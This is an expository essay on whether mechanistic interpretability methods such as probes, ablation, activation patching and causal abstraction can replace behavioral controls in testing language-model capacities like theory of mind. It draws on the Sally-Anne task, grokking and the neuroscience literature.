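# Mechanistic evidence as a substitute for behavioral controls in testing what language models can do

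## How experiments rule out other explanations, and how researchers look inside a model

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Language models can now add numbers, answer questions about what the characters in a story believe, and describe their own reasoning. It is hard to tell whether a right answer shows that a model has the ability being tested. Psychologists face the same problem with children and animals, and they address it with controlled experiments, using tasks that, as far as they can tell, a subject can pass only by using the ability. Some researchers doubt that this approach carries over to language models and propose instead to examine how the network computes its answer. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps that a person can follow.

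Here, a capacity is an ability, such as addition or reasoning about beliefs, that researchers want a task to measure. An alternative route is a way of passing the task without that capacity. A behavioral control is a changed or matched version of the task that a subject taking the alternative route will fail. A mechanism is the set of parts inside a model that produce a given behavior, along with the steps they carry out to produce it.

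### The Sally-Anne task

The classic example of such a design is a puppet play. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) tested whether autistic children can attribute beliefs to other people, which is part of what psychologists call theory of mind. An experimenter acted out a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The child will point to the box if they go by where the marble really is, and to the basket if they go by what Sally believes.

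The test works mainly because the character's belief is false. If nobody had moved the marble, both children would point to the same place, and their answers would not distinguish them. Psychologists use the term "false-belief task" for any story in which a character believes something the listener knows to be wrong, followed by a question about that belief.

The experimenters also added further checks. They asked which doll was which, where the marble really was, and where it had been in the beginning, to distinguish children who had lost track of the story from those who had followed it but still answered the belief question wrongly. They then repeated the story with a new hiding place, the experimenter's pocket. Children who failed now pointed to the pocket and never to the box, which rules out a fixed preference for one position. To test whether general intellectual delay explained the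 failures, the experimenters used comparison groups. Of 27 typically developing preschoolers, 23 passed the belief question on both trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, while 16 of 20 autistic children failed it on both. Yet the autistic children had a higher mental age than the children with Down's syndrome, by about two and a half years on a verbal test, and every child in the study answered the control questions correctly.

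The remaining explanation was that the belief question might simply be harder than the others. To test this, an experimenter needs a second task that is equally hard but doesn't involve anyone's thoughts. *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, an article in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, describes such a task, which Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally photographs the ball before Anne moves it, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture.

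Nearly all of these checks protect against misreading a failure, which leaves successes easier to misread. In the standard story, the basket is the right answer both to the belief question and to the question of where the marble was at the beginning, so a child who confused the two questions would pass. Psychologists can accept that gap because of what they know about children from other evidence.

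### What the test takes for granted about people

That outside knowledge matters, and it does not automatically apply to a new kind of subject. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, argue that a test is valid only relative to background assumptions about the subjects who take it. For theory of mind in people, these assumptions have independent support, because the ability appears early, is specific to agents, and can vary separately from general intelligence. Psychologists also assume, usually without needing to say so, that a four-year-old has not read the story and its answer hundreds of times.

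None of this comes with a language model. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) observe in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that tests from developmental psychology control for simple perceptual features and for visible signs that accompany mental states. The designers of these tests had no reason to ask whether the items differed enough from anything in a subject's training data.

Failures are also ambiguous evidence of what a model can do. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system is able to compute under good conditions, from performance, how it scores on a given occasion. A person who misunderstands a very long sentence may still know the grammar of the language. Millière and Buckner point out that a model may likewise make some errors despite having the competence, and may also score well without it.

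### Alternative routes open to a language model

A test can be passed by a method that requires no intelligence. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and watches whether the subject touches its own forehead when it sees its reflection. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass, but that would not show that it recognizes itself or that the test is worthless for children. For language models, at least four methods of this kind deserve attention.

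A model may reproduce a memorized answer, because training text includes psychology papers and many retellings of the Sally-Anne story. Researchers can write new items, but the usual checks look for matching strings of text and miss paraphrases of old ones. New items also become less useful if a company keeps updating a model on the questions it got wrong, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". They compare this to a multiplication program that consists of a lookup table and gains one entry after every error, so its score rises but its method never changes. They propose testing openly available models that stay fixed.

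*Word statistics.* Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen merely because forks and kitchens often appear together in text. Researchers can control for this by swapping the rooms, which makes the kitchen the wrong answer.

In a multiple-choice test, the correct option may share more words with the question than the wrong options do. A model that picks the option that shares the most words will then do well on any subject. Test writers can remove such surface cues once they notice them.

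*General-purpose computation.* A model may also solve the item with machinery it uses for all kinds of text. Millière and Buckner describe one well-studied example, the induction head, a component that continues repeated patterns. After "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". Similar machinery might link a name to the place last mentioned with it and so arrive at "basket" without representing a belief. Rewording the story would not expose this route. Exposing it requires a matched task with the same structure but no minds in it, such as the false photograph task.

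Controls designed for models can be revealing. Muchovej and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, came close to human judgments in a simple story about fruit in containers. But its predictions for a logically equivalent story about film screenings had a correlation of only 0.48 with its predictions for the fruit story.

Each control rules out only an explanation that somebody has thought of. The training text of a large model is too big to read through, and companies often keep it secret, so nobody can tell when the list of explanations is complete. Extra controls can also make an item more elaborate, and a failure is then weaker evidence about beliefs in particular. One variant of the false-belief task puts popcorn in a transparent bag labeled "chocolate" and asks what a character who finds the bag believes is in it. Hu and colleagues stress that a subject can fail this item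 because it lacks knowledge about transparent plastic. People do worse on such variants as well. Behavioral controls also have a limit in principle. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run radically different computations.

Telling such models apart requires access to their internal activity. Outsiders have this access for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but usually not for frontier models, the most capable current systems.

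### The parts of a transformer

The models discussed here are transformers, a network design from 2017. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in slightly simplified form. Only six parts of the architecture matter for the experiments below.

A transformer first splits its input into *tokens*, which may be words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses "226 − 68 =" as its running example. Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, splits this prompt into four tokens because it treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

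Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, which the model then revises in a series of *layers*. A layer does not overwrite the vector. It adds to it:

`new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output`

Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Each token position has its own stream, and every component reads from the streams and writes to them.

The attention output comes from several *attention heads*. Each head moves information from earlier positions to the current one, for example from the position of "68" to the position of the equals sign. The other term comes from the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of *MLP neurons*. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the stream, then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that number.

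After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's *logit*. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The model gets the subtraction right when "158" has the highest logit at the equals sign.

Because every contribution is added to the rest, a researcher can isolate the output of one head or neuron and change it without affecting other components until the change reaches them. The methods below use this property to different degrees and are ordered by the strength of the claims they can support, weakest first.

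### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal activity. Nikankin and colleagues, for instance, trained a separate linear classifier for each layer and position to pick the answer to the sum out of 1,000 possible answers, using the vector at that point. When a probe succeeds on prompts it has not seen, the vector contains the answer in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

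A probe may find information in a model that the model itself does not extract. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, an observer could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond does not use the word. A probe can also track something that merely correlates with its target. For example, if a probe for Sally's belief is trained only on stories in which she believes the marble is where it started, it may have learned to detect the marble's starting place rather than her belief.

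Following work in philosophy, Millière and Buckner list three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents something: the pattern carries information about the thing, it influences behavior in a way that fits the task, and it can be wrong. A probe tests only the first condition. Barez and colleagues add that a probe can become part of a causal argument once researchers use the direction it finds to change the model's activity.

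### Ablation

The simplest such change is ablation, which means switching off a component, or setting it to its average value, and measuring which abilities the model loses. Neuroscientists reason the same way from brain injuries. If a model can no longer subtract after researchers ablate a certain attention head, that head mattered for subtraction in that model, which is more than any probe can show.

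The head's contribution remains uncertain. Single neurons often help encode several unrelated concepts, and a concept is typically spread over many neurons, so removing one unit disturbs much more than the function under study. A drop in the score may therefore reflect general damage. Networks also tend to degrade gradually, so a small drop does not prove that a component was unused.

A more refined variant removes a piece of information and leaves the components in place. Researchers train a linear probe to detect a concept, remove the information it uses from the model's activity, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe can detect the concept. If the model then does worse at its task, it probably used the removed information. This connects what a probe finds to the model's behavior, but only for information in a form that linear probes can detect.

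### Activation patching

Whereas ablation removes part of a model's internal activity, activation patching replaces it with activity recorded on another input. Researchers then observe how the output changes. In the standard example, a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". The researcher runs the Germany prompt again but inserts one component's activity from the France run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carried information about the country, and the model used it.

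To find the parts that matter for arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues ran a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", whose answer *r* is 158, and inserted activity from an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer *r′* is 38. They scored each replacement by its effect on the probabilities of both answers:

`E = 1/2 [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]`

`P` is a probability before the replacement, and `P*` is the same probability after it. The first fraction grows when the foreign answer becomes more likely, and the second grows when the original answer becomes less likely.

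For example, if the probability of 158 falls from 0.80 to 0.20 and the probability of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.31, the first fraction is (0.31 − 0.01)/0.01 = 30, the second is (0.80 − 0.20)/0.20 = 3, and E is half their sum, 16.5. Almost all of that comes from the first fraction, because 38 was so improbable at the start. If 38 had started at 0.001 and gained the same 0.30, E would be 151.5, although the model's behavior would hardly differ. E has no upper limit and is not a proportion. Researchers use it to rank components and average it over many prompts, so a few prompts with very small starting probabilities can strongly affect the average.

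A large effect means that the component carried information that differs between the two prompts and matters for the answer. The choice of prompts determines what that information could be. "226 − 68" and "21 + 17" differ in both numbers, in the operation and in the result, and a component that carries any one of these may show an effect. The France and Germany prompts differ in a single word, so a positive result there is more informative. Researchers who use patching therefore need closely matched inputs to rule out other explanations, just as psychologists do.

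### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers patch one component after another to find the ones that matter. They then assemble these into a circuit, a small set of model components that accounts for most of the model's behavior on a task. Ablating a single component tests whether the model needs it. To test whether a circuit is enough on its own, researchers leave it intact and set everything outside it to average values.

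Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains under this treatment:

`faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)`

"Nothing" is the model's score when researchers set every component to its average. They subtract this score because even then the model gives the right answer some weight. Suppose, for illustration, that the circuit scores 0.97, the model with averaged components 0.25 and the full model 1. Faithfulness is then (0.97 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.72/0.75 = 0.96.

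To calculate the 96 percent figure, Nikankin and colleagues scored each prompt by dividing the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token, so the figure is not the share of sums the circuit gets right. On a single prompt, a score of 0.97 means that some wrong token had a slightly higher logit than the correct answer. They also used only prompts that the full model answers correctly, so the figure does not explain the model's errors. A high value also does not show what the circuit computes, since a highly faithful circuit could be a lookup table.

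### Causal abstraction

To claim that a network follows a particular procedure, researchers have to write the procedure down and derive predictions from it. The theory of causal abstraction defines what counts as a match between the procedure and the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate it with a puzzle about four shapes in a row, where the answer is "true" if both the first pair and the second pair consist of identical shapes, or if neither does. A simple algorithm for the puzzle uses two intermediate variables to record whether each pair is identical, and outputs "true" if the variables have the same value.

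The researcher now proposes that a certain group of neurons plays the role of the first variable and tests this with an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a predicted result. Suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair is identical and the second is not, so the answer is "false". The source input is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where the first pair is not identical. Copying the first variable's value from source to base makes both variables "false", so the algorithm's answer flips to "true". If the proposal is right, copying the activity of the chosen neurons from the source run to the base run must also flip the network's answer. If the network's answer matches the algorithm's for every such exchange, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. A purely behavioral test is the smallest case of this scheme, in which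 the causal model has only two variables, input and output.

Perfect agreement is unlikely in networks that have learned complex tasks, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) grants. The usual measure is therefore graded. Interchange intervention accuracy is how often the network and the simple causal model give the same answer after the same change:

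`accuracy = exchanges with the same answer / exchanges tested`

The same paper extends the measure to variables spread over many neurons. Researchers first rotate the coordinates used to describe a layer's activity, then exchange values along the new axes.

A toy network in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how looking inside a model differs from behavioral testing. The network takes two inputs, each true or false, and should answer "true" only when both are true. It has two internal neurons, and it answers "true" when their values add up to more than 1. The first neuron weights the first input by 0.45 and the second by 0.05; the other neuron weights them by 0.05 and 0.50. The network answers correctly for all four possible input combinations, so no behavioral test could detect a flaw in it.

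Another hypothesis is that the first neuron represents the first input and the second neuron represents the second. To test this, we run the network on (false, true) but give the first neuron the value it has on (true, false). Both inputs now count as true, so by the rule the output should be "true". Instead, the network adds 0.45 and 0.50, gets 0.95, and outputs "false". There are 16 possible exchanges for each neuron, and six of the 32 fail in this way, for an accuracy of 26/32, or 81.25 percent. The failures occur because each neuron's value also depends on the other input, which causes no errors on ordinary inputs.

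How much this should count against the network is debatable, because the exchange put it into a state that no input could produce, and a mechanism arguably shouldn't have to work under conditions it never meets. The theory also doesn't specify which exchanges researchers should test, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) makes explicit, and the choice can make a weak match look better than it is. In the toy example, the rule yields "false" after 24 of the 32 exchanges, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75 percent. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which exchanges were tested and what a network that had learned nothing would have scored on them.

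## The case for examining the mechanism

If researchers can never finish listing the ways a model might pass a test, they could try to find out which way it used. The philosophers Raphaël Millière, Cameron Buckner and Charles Rathkopf have defended this idea in several papers. Put together, their papers give an argument in five steps:

1. A score on a task supports a capacity only if researchers have excluded the other ways of getting that score.
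2. With people, researchers exclude many of these by relying on background assumptions about how people work.
3. Those assumptions lack support for language models.
4. The list of alternative routes open to a model has no known end, so behavioral controls alone can never exclude them all.
5. An intervention on the model's internal activity shows which route it took.

If all of this holds, a researcher who finds the mechanism no longer has to eliminate the alternatives one by one. Millière and Buckner concluded in 2024 that serious research on what models can do should go beyond behavioral tests, but they did not propose abandoning those tests. In *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), they recommend using both kinds of evidence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, likewise describe mechanistic studies as a supplement to careful behavioral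 experiments. The full argument would go further than these philosophers do, because it would let mechanistic evidence replace behavioral controls.

### Whether behavioral tests can exclude the alternatives

A score can count as evidence before every other explanation is ruled out. How much it counts depends on how likely the model was to get that score some other way. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass any test of conversation by looking up each remark in a database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner point out that language models differ from this machine because they produce text that is not in their training data and can memorize only a limited amount.

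A behavioral test alone can sometimes rule out memorized answers. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, while a training set contains trillions of words, so a model that correctly multiplies pairs drawn at random can't be recalling the products. It might still be using a procedure that fails for longer numbers.

The point about background assumptions is harder to dispute, although researchers do know some things about models. They know the architecture, and mathematicians have proved limits on what a transformer can compute. Researchers who train a small model themselves also control its training data, which outsiders cannot do for a large commercial model. Millière and Buckner cite models trained only on text in which every subject stands next to its verb. These models still chose the right verb form when many words separated the two, which they could not have copied from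 their training text.

The argument that there are always more alternative explanations for a model's behavior is partly logical. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers fit the rule that cats have pointy ears and dogs have floppy ones, but they fit equally well the rule that cats have slitted pupils and dogs have round ones. A picture of a dog with pointy ears would distinguish the two rules, but in practice researchers may not think of both. Budding also describes an image classifier that recognized horses by a watermark on the horse pictures in its training data. Nobody noticed at first because the test pictures came from the same collection.

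In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar problem in a prominent claim about Centaur, a model other researchers made by training the language model Llama 3.1 70B further on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Those researchers proposed Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition, partly because it predicts people's choices so well. Da Pelo and colleagues, who developed the LAPITHS framework to check such claims, call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer human-like computation from human-like performance.

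They concentrated on one experiment, the two-step task. A player picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70 percent of the time and to the other planet 30 percent of the time. On arrival the player picks one of two aliens, who may have treasure, with chances that drift over time. People play partly by repeating what paid off and partly by working out which rocket leads where. A model's score is its average negative log-likelihood over *n* choices:

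`NLL = −(1/n) × sum of log p(the choice the person made)`

Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores log 2, or about 0.693. Centaur scored 0.51, which corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 0.60. Da Pelo and colleagues then tested five general-purpose models with no special training on these experiments, giving them retrieved documents about the task's rewards. These models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, which corresponds to probabilities of 0.58 to 0.56. A conventional mathematical model of the task scored 0.61.

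The match is less exact than these figures suggest. In the paper's own approximate test, four of the five systems fit people's choices significantly worse than Centaur. The paper also relies on probabilities estimated by asking each question 150 times, whereas Centaur's makers read them directly from the model. Most importantly, removing reward information about the current trial from the documents raised the scores of the two systems with reported results to 0.669 and 0.688, close to guessing. The good fit therefore came largely from the documents, which apparently contained outcomes that a player could not yet know. This makes the systems weak competitors to Centaur, but it also supports the worry about scores, since a system came close to Centaur's score by a method clearly unlike human learning.

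None of this shows how Centaur makes its predictions. Da Pelo and colleagues assess its design against four mechanisms that theories of human learning call for, and score it 0.17 out of 1. They credit Centaur only with keeping information available between the first choice and the outcome. They give it no credit for combining the rockets' probabilities with the value of each planet, because they find no explicit representation of those probabilities in its architecture. This is an inference from the design, and to test it, researchers would have to look for the probabilities in Centaur's activity and change them to see whether its predictions change.

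### What an intervention can settle

For example, a model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will choose "is", so the sentence works as a behavioral control for that one shortcut. To find out what the model relies on, researchers can erase information about singular and plural from its activations. Millière and Buckner report that this makes a model worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is strong evidence that it uses the information.

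They also propose a way to study errors. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can check whether a probe reads the subject as plural at that moment, then shift the model's internal activity toward singular. If the probe reads "plural" and the shift corrects the verb, the model probably had the subject's number wrong. If the probe reads "singular" all along, the model had the right information but used it wrongly, which researchers couldn't tell from the verb alone.

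Budding gives a more general reason to prefer mechanistic evidence. A rule that describes the structure producing a model's answers predicts what will happen when someone changes the model's internal activity, which a rule that merely fits the answers does not. Budding calls such a structure tacit knowledge when the system never states the rule.

Interventions can also provide evidence against alternative explanations that nobody has thought of. If a circuit accounts for nearly everything a model does on a set of inputs, any other mechanism can contribute little on those inputs. Behavioral controls can't provide this kind of evidence, and this is the strongest argument for examining the mechanism.

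However, the evidence covers only the inputs that researchers tested. In the argument "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly," the conclusion follows from the premises but is false. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models can form a circuit that handles such arguments on any subject, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when logic and fact conflict. Researchers who patched only arguments about invented animals would find the general circuit and miss the override. The list of inputs that might matter is therefore as open-ended as the list of alternative routes.

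Researchers must also decide how to describe what they find. Suppose a prompt says that Sally hides her marble in a basket, and an attention head copies "basket" from that sentence to the end of the prompt. "Copying a word" correctly describes what the head does. Whether the model is also tracking a belief depends on what the rest of the network does with the word, and on what counts as tracking a belief. Millière and Buckner note that some circuits are better described as a collection of rough rules than as a single algorithm. They consider even an approximate description useful if it predicts how the model will respond to new inputs and interventions.

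### When a failure hides a competence

So far the worry has been that a model might pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers pay too little attention to the opposite case, in which a model has the ability but fails. They call the cause of such a failure an auxiliary factor when it is unrelated to the ability being tested.

One such factor is an extra demand in the task. A model may give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied" but still answer wrongly when asked which is the better sentence. The question requires it to make explicit judgments about grammar, a separate skill. Test conditions can also be unequal. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and training. With a few examples in the prompt,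 the models did as well as people or better.

A model may also have too little computation available. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can process a sentence repeatedly before answering. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds of processing it favored "jars", but with more rounds it switched to "glow sticks".

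In all these cases researchers found the hidden ability by changing the test, without examining the mechanism. Evidence from inside the model matters more when people disagree about whether a demand is auxiliary. For example, models solve puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but do worse when the puzzle uses a scrambled alphabet. Some researchers conclude that the models can't reason by analogy in general. Others reply that the scrambled version requires counting, which the models are bad at. Millière and Rathkopf's criterion is whether the failure comes from the parts that produce the model's successes or from other parts. Applying this criterion requires internal evidence. Millière and Buckner also warn that researchers can protect almost any theory by blaming failures on performance limits for which they have no independent evidence, and internal evidence guards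 against this.

Millière and Rathkopf's remaining factor is mechanistic interference, in which one process inside a network disrupts another that could solve the problem. Their main example comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. The network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30 percent of them. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

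To find out what had happened, Nanda and colleagues first worked out how the trained network adds. It represents numbers as rotations, using waves of five frequencies. Removing these frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others, about 95 percent of the total, improved it slightly.

They then went back to earlier stages of training and measured the network's loss, a penalty that grows as the right answer becomes less probable, in two altered versions of the network:

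- *Restricted loss* keeps only the five frequencies, to show how well the general circuit works on its own.
- *Excluded loss* removes only those five, to show how well the network does by memorization.

The network first memorized the training pairs. The general circuit then grew gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy rose suddenly only at the end, as weight decay, which constantly pushes the network's parameters toward zero, removed the memorized answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same order in a network that learned group operations, which are rules for combining two elements and include modular addition. In that network, the circuit formed between about 2,200 and 87,000 passes through the data, and the loss on unseen examples dropped only after that.

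Anyone judging by test scores during the long plateau would have concluded that the network could only memorize. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the process as a transition from rote memorization to "principled understanding". Barez and colleagues report that researchers who explained grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit used that explanation to predict two new effects, and then observed both. In one, a network that has already generalized goes back to memorizing when it trains further on too little data.

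The result is less helpful for judging a model that is still failing. Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to look for because they had already studied the successful network. A model that never succeeds gives researchers no finished circuit to study. The circuit was also incomplete for much of the plateau, so the network had at most part of the competence then. It is also debatable whether a network "can" add if it does so only after someone removes most of its activity. Saying that this network could add is reasonable because the researchers made the same cut for every pair of numbers and so did not supply any answers. A more flexible intervention might create the ability that researchers were looking for.

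The contrast between memorizing and computing depends on the level of description. Millière and Buckner observe that the general circuit begins by looking up a memorized rotation for each number, but the procedure as a whole works for pairs the network has never seen. They use the result to argue that transformers can learn general rules and need not be giant lookup tables. The result does show that this is possible, but the network did only one task and a large language model does a great many, so we cannot infer from the experiment how often memorized answers hide a general ability in such a model.

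### How much mechanistic evidence exists

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from October 2026, distinguish three levels of evidence. They illustrate them with a false-belief story in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away. Behavioral evidence is the model's answer when asked where Maxi will look. Representational evidence shows that a probe can read where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. For mechanistic evidence, researchers change the encoded belief from blue to green and see whether the model now answers "green".

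The authors consider mechanistic evidence the strongest of the three, but they see the best support for a capacity where all three agree. They rate the amount of research available on language models as follows:

| Capacity | Behavioral | Representational | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | extensive | growing | sparse |
| World models | growing | growing | growing |
| Theory of mind | extensive | sparse | sparse |
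| Self-knowledge | growing | sparse | sparse |
| Consciousness | sparse | hardly any | sparse |

A world model here is an internal representation of an environment, such as the positions on a game board. The paper concludes that behavioral evidence dominates in every area. This slightly overstates its own ratings for world models and consciousness, but the gap between behavioral and mechanistic evidence is wide for theory of mind. The paper attributes the shortage of mechanistic evidence mainly to limited access to parameters, which restricts most of this work to small models and narrow tasks. Companies can study their own frontier models, but outsiders then have trouble replicating the results. The paper lists no mechanistic studies of language models that act as agents, using tools or working with other models.

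## The case for starting from behavior

Better access to parameters would ease the shortage of mechanistic evidence, but some philosophers doubt that the added evidence would settle which capacities a model has. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers should first observe what models do across many situations and let those observations guide the internal work. They criticize a common form of argument in which researchers find an internal state, compare it with a list of features that belief, desire or intention should have, and conclude that the model has that mental state if the features match.

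### Belief and acceptance

A treasurer planning a budget may assume that a foundation will refuse a grant, because running out of money would be a disaster, and still believe that the foundation will probably pay. Philosophers call the treasurer's assumption an acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Beliefs and acceptances both guide action, and both have to fit with a person's other assumptions. But unlike a belief, which should respond to evidence and not to the stakes alone, an acceptance may change when only the stakes do.

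Friedman and Duede mainly argue that current internal methods are too coarse to tell whether a model believes a statement or merely accepts it. To look for beliefs, researchers typically show a model statements such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and train a probe to tell the true ones from the false ones. But nothing is at stake in these statements, so even a probe that tracks truth itself could give the same result either way.

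An intervention does not close this gap by itself. The philosopher Iwan Williams explained on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that researchers can alter a model's activity so that it answers as if Paris were not the capital of France. The altered state therefore guides the model's answers, but an acceptance would do the same. To tell whether the state is an acceptance, an experimenter has to raise the stakes while holding the evidence fixed, and then change the evidence while holding the stakes fixed.

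Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more optimistic about internal methods. According to Friedman and Duede, Goldstein and Levinstein hold that we have less behavioral evidence about language models than about people but perfect access to the models' internals. But that access is of little use if nobody has recorded the model's internals in situations where belief and acceptance differ.

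The proposed test has a weakness. Some philosophers hold that human beliefs are fragmented, so a person can believe something in one setting and not in another. Friedman and Duede cite this view as a further reason to observe many contexts. But the view also blurs their distinction, because a belief could then vary with context too, and an experimenter would have to show that the variation depends on the stakes in particular.

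Internal methods have also overcome similar problems. One early truth probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones. Researchers later found one direction in a model's activity that tracks truth on new topics, and another that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated.

### The parallel with neuroscience

Friedman and Duede model their argument on *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, a 2017 critique of brain research by Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues. The paper argues that switching a circuit on or off can show that it causes a behavior without showing what the circuit computes. Similarly, nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather, but someone who already knows that birds fly by flapping their wings can work out what feathers contribute.

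Their most useful example is the weakly electric fish, which surrounds itself with an electric field and locates objects in the dark by sensing distortions in the field. When two fish emit fields at the same frequency, they shift their frequencies to avoid jamming each other. Researchers learned to trigger this response by playing a fish a slightly altered copy of its own signal, and the neurobiologist Walter Heiligenberg traced the circuit behind the response from the senses to the muscles.

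From then on, researchers typically studied these fish by distorting the field across the whole body. Fish treat such a signal as communication, whereas prey disturbs only a small patch of the field. Researchers learned this only after tracking fish in three dimensions as they caught prey and computing the signals that reached the brain during the hunt. When they applied small, local distortions, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that processes local signals differently from whole-body ones.

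Heiligenberg's circuit was real, but the stimuli used to find it could not reveal the filter. A circuit that researchers find using short, simple prompts may be incomplete in the same way. Watching the fish hunt only showed researchers which stimulus to try, and they still had to study the brain to find the filter, so behavior does not replace internal evidence. Krakauer and colleagues recommend studying behavior before the brain in most cases. They hold that behavioral work provides understanding and that interventions test causes.

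Krakauer and colleagues also cite a study in which Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor running three video games. Jonas and Kording could record from every transistor and switch transistors off, but they did not recover the chip's design, which engineers know completely. Krakauer and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any hypothesis about what the chip had to do, and note that the data covered ten seconds during which nobody was playing.

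Some networks are less opaque. Nanda and colleagues worked out how their small network adds, but that network had a single, exactly defined task. Nobody can define as exactly what a large language model does when it follows a story. Causal abstraction partly answers the criticism because it starts with a hypothesis about the procedure and then tests it.

### Whether a mechanism is necessary or sufficient

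Cappelen and Dever (2025) take a more radical position in *Going Whole Hog*, which defends the view that ChatGPT is a complete thinker and language user. They start from plain observations, for example that ChatGPT understands the questions people ask it. They argue that discovering a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing how a system thinks.

To show that it is not necessary, Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with all the rules of grammar, but who normally talks by adapting remembered sentences. Now and then the module checks the results and corrects the shortcuts. They hold that this speaker follows the rules of grammar, although a brain recording made during speech would show only the shortcuts. The corrections could also come from outside the speaker's head, either from a linguist or from the shared practice of a community.

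If the module is in the head, the example shows only that researchers must look beyond the moment of speaking. An external module is a bigger problem, because no examination of the speaker would find it. But then the example stretches what it means to have a capacity. Shortcuts that somebody has corrected on ordinary sentences may fail on unusual ones, and a test of grammatical competence is meant to detect such failures. Cappelen and Dever could call the failure a mistake in following the rules, while a psychologist might conclude that the speaker never had them.

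Cappelen and Dever's argument against sufficiency concerns a network that identifies animals in pictures. Researchers generate the image that activates one neuron most strongly, notice that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the network recognizes dogs partly by their snouts. Cappelen and Dever object that the image is only an arrangement of pixels and that the researchers supplied the label. Similarly, if a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought of Aristotle, it would not follow that you were thinking about Argentina.

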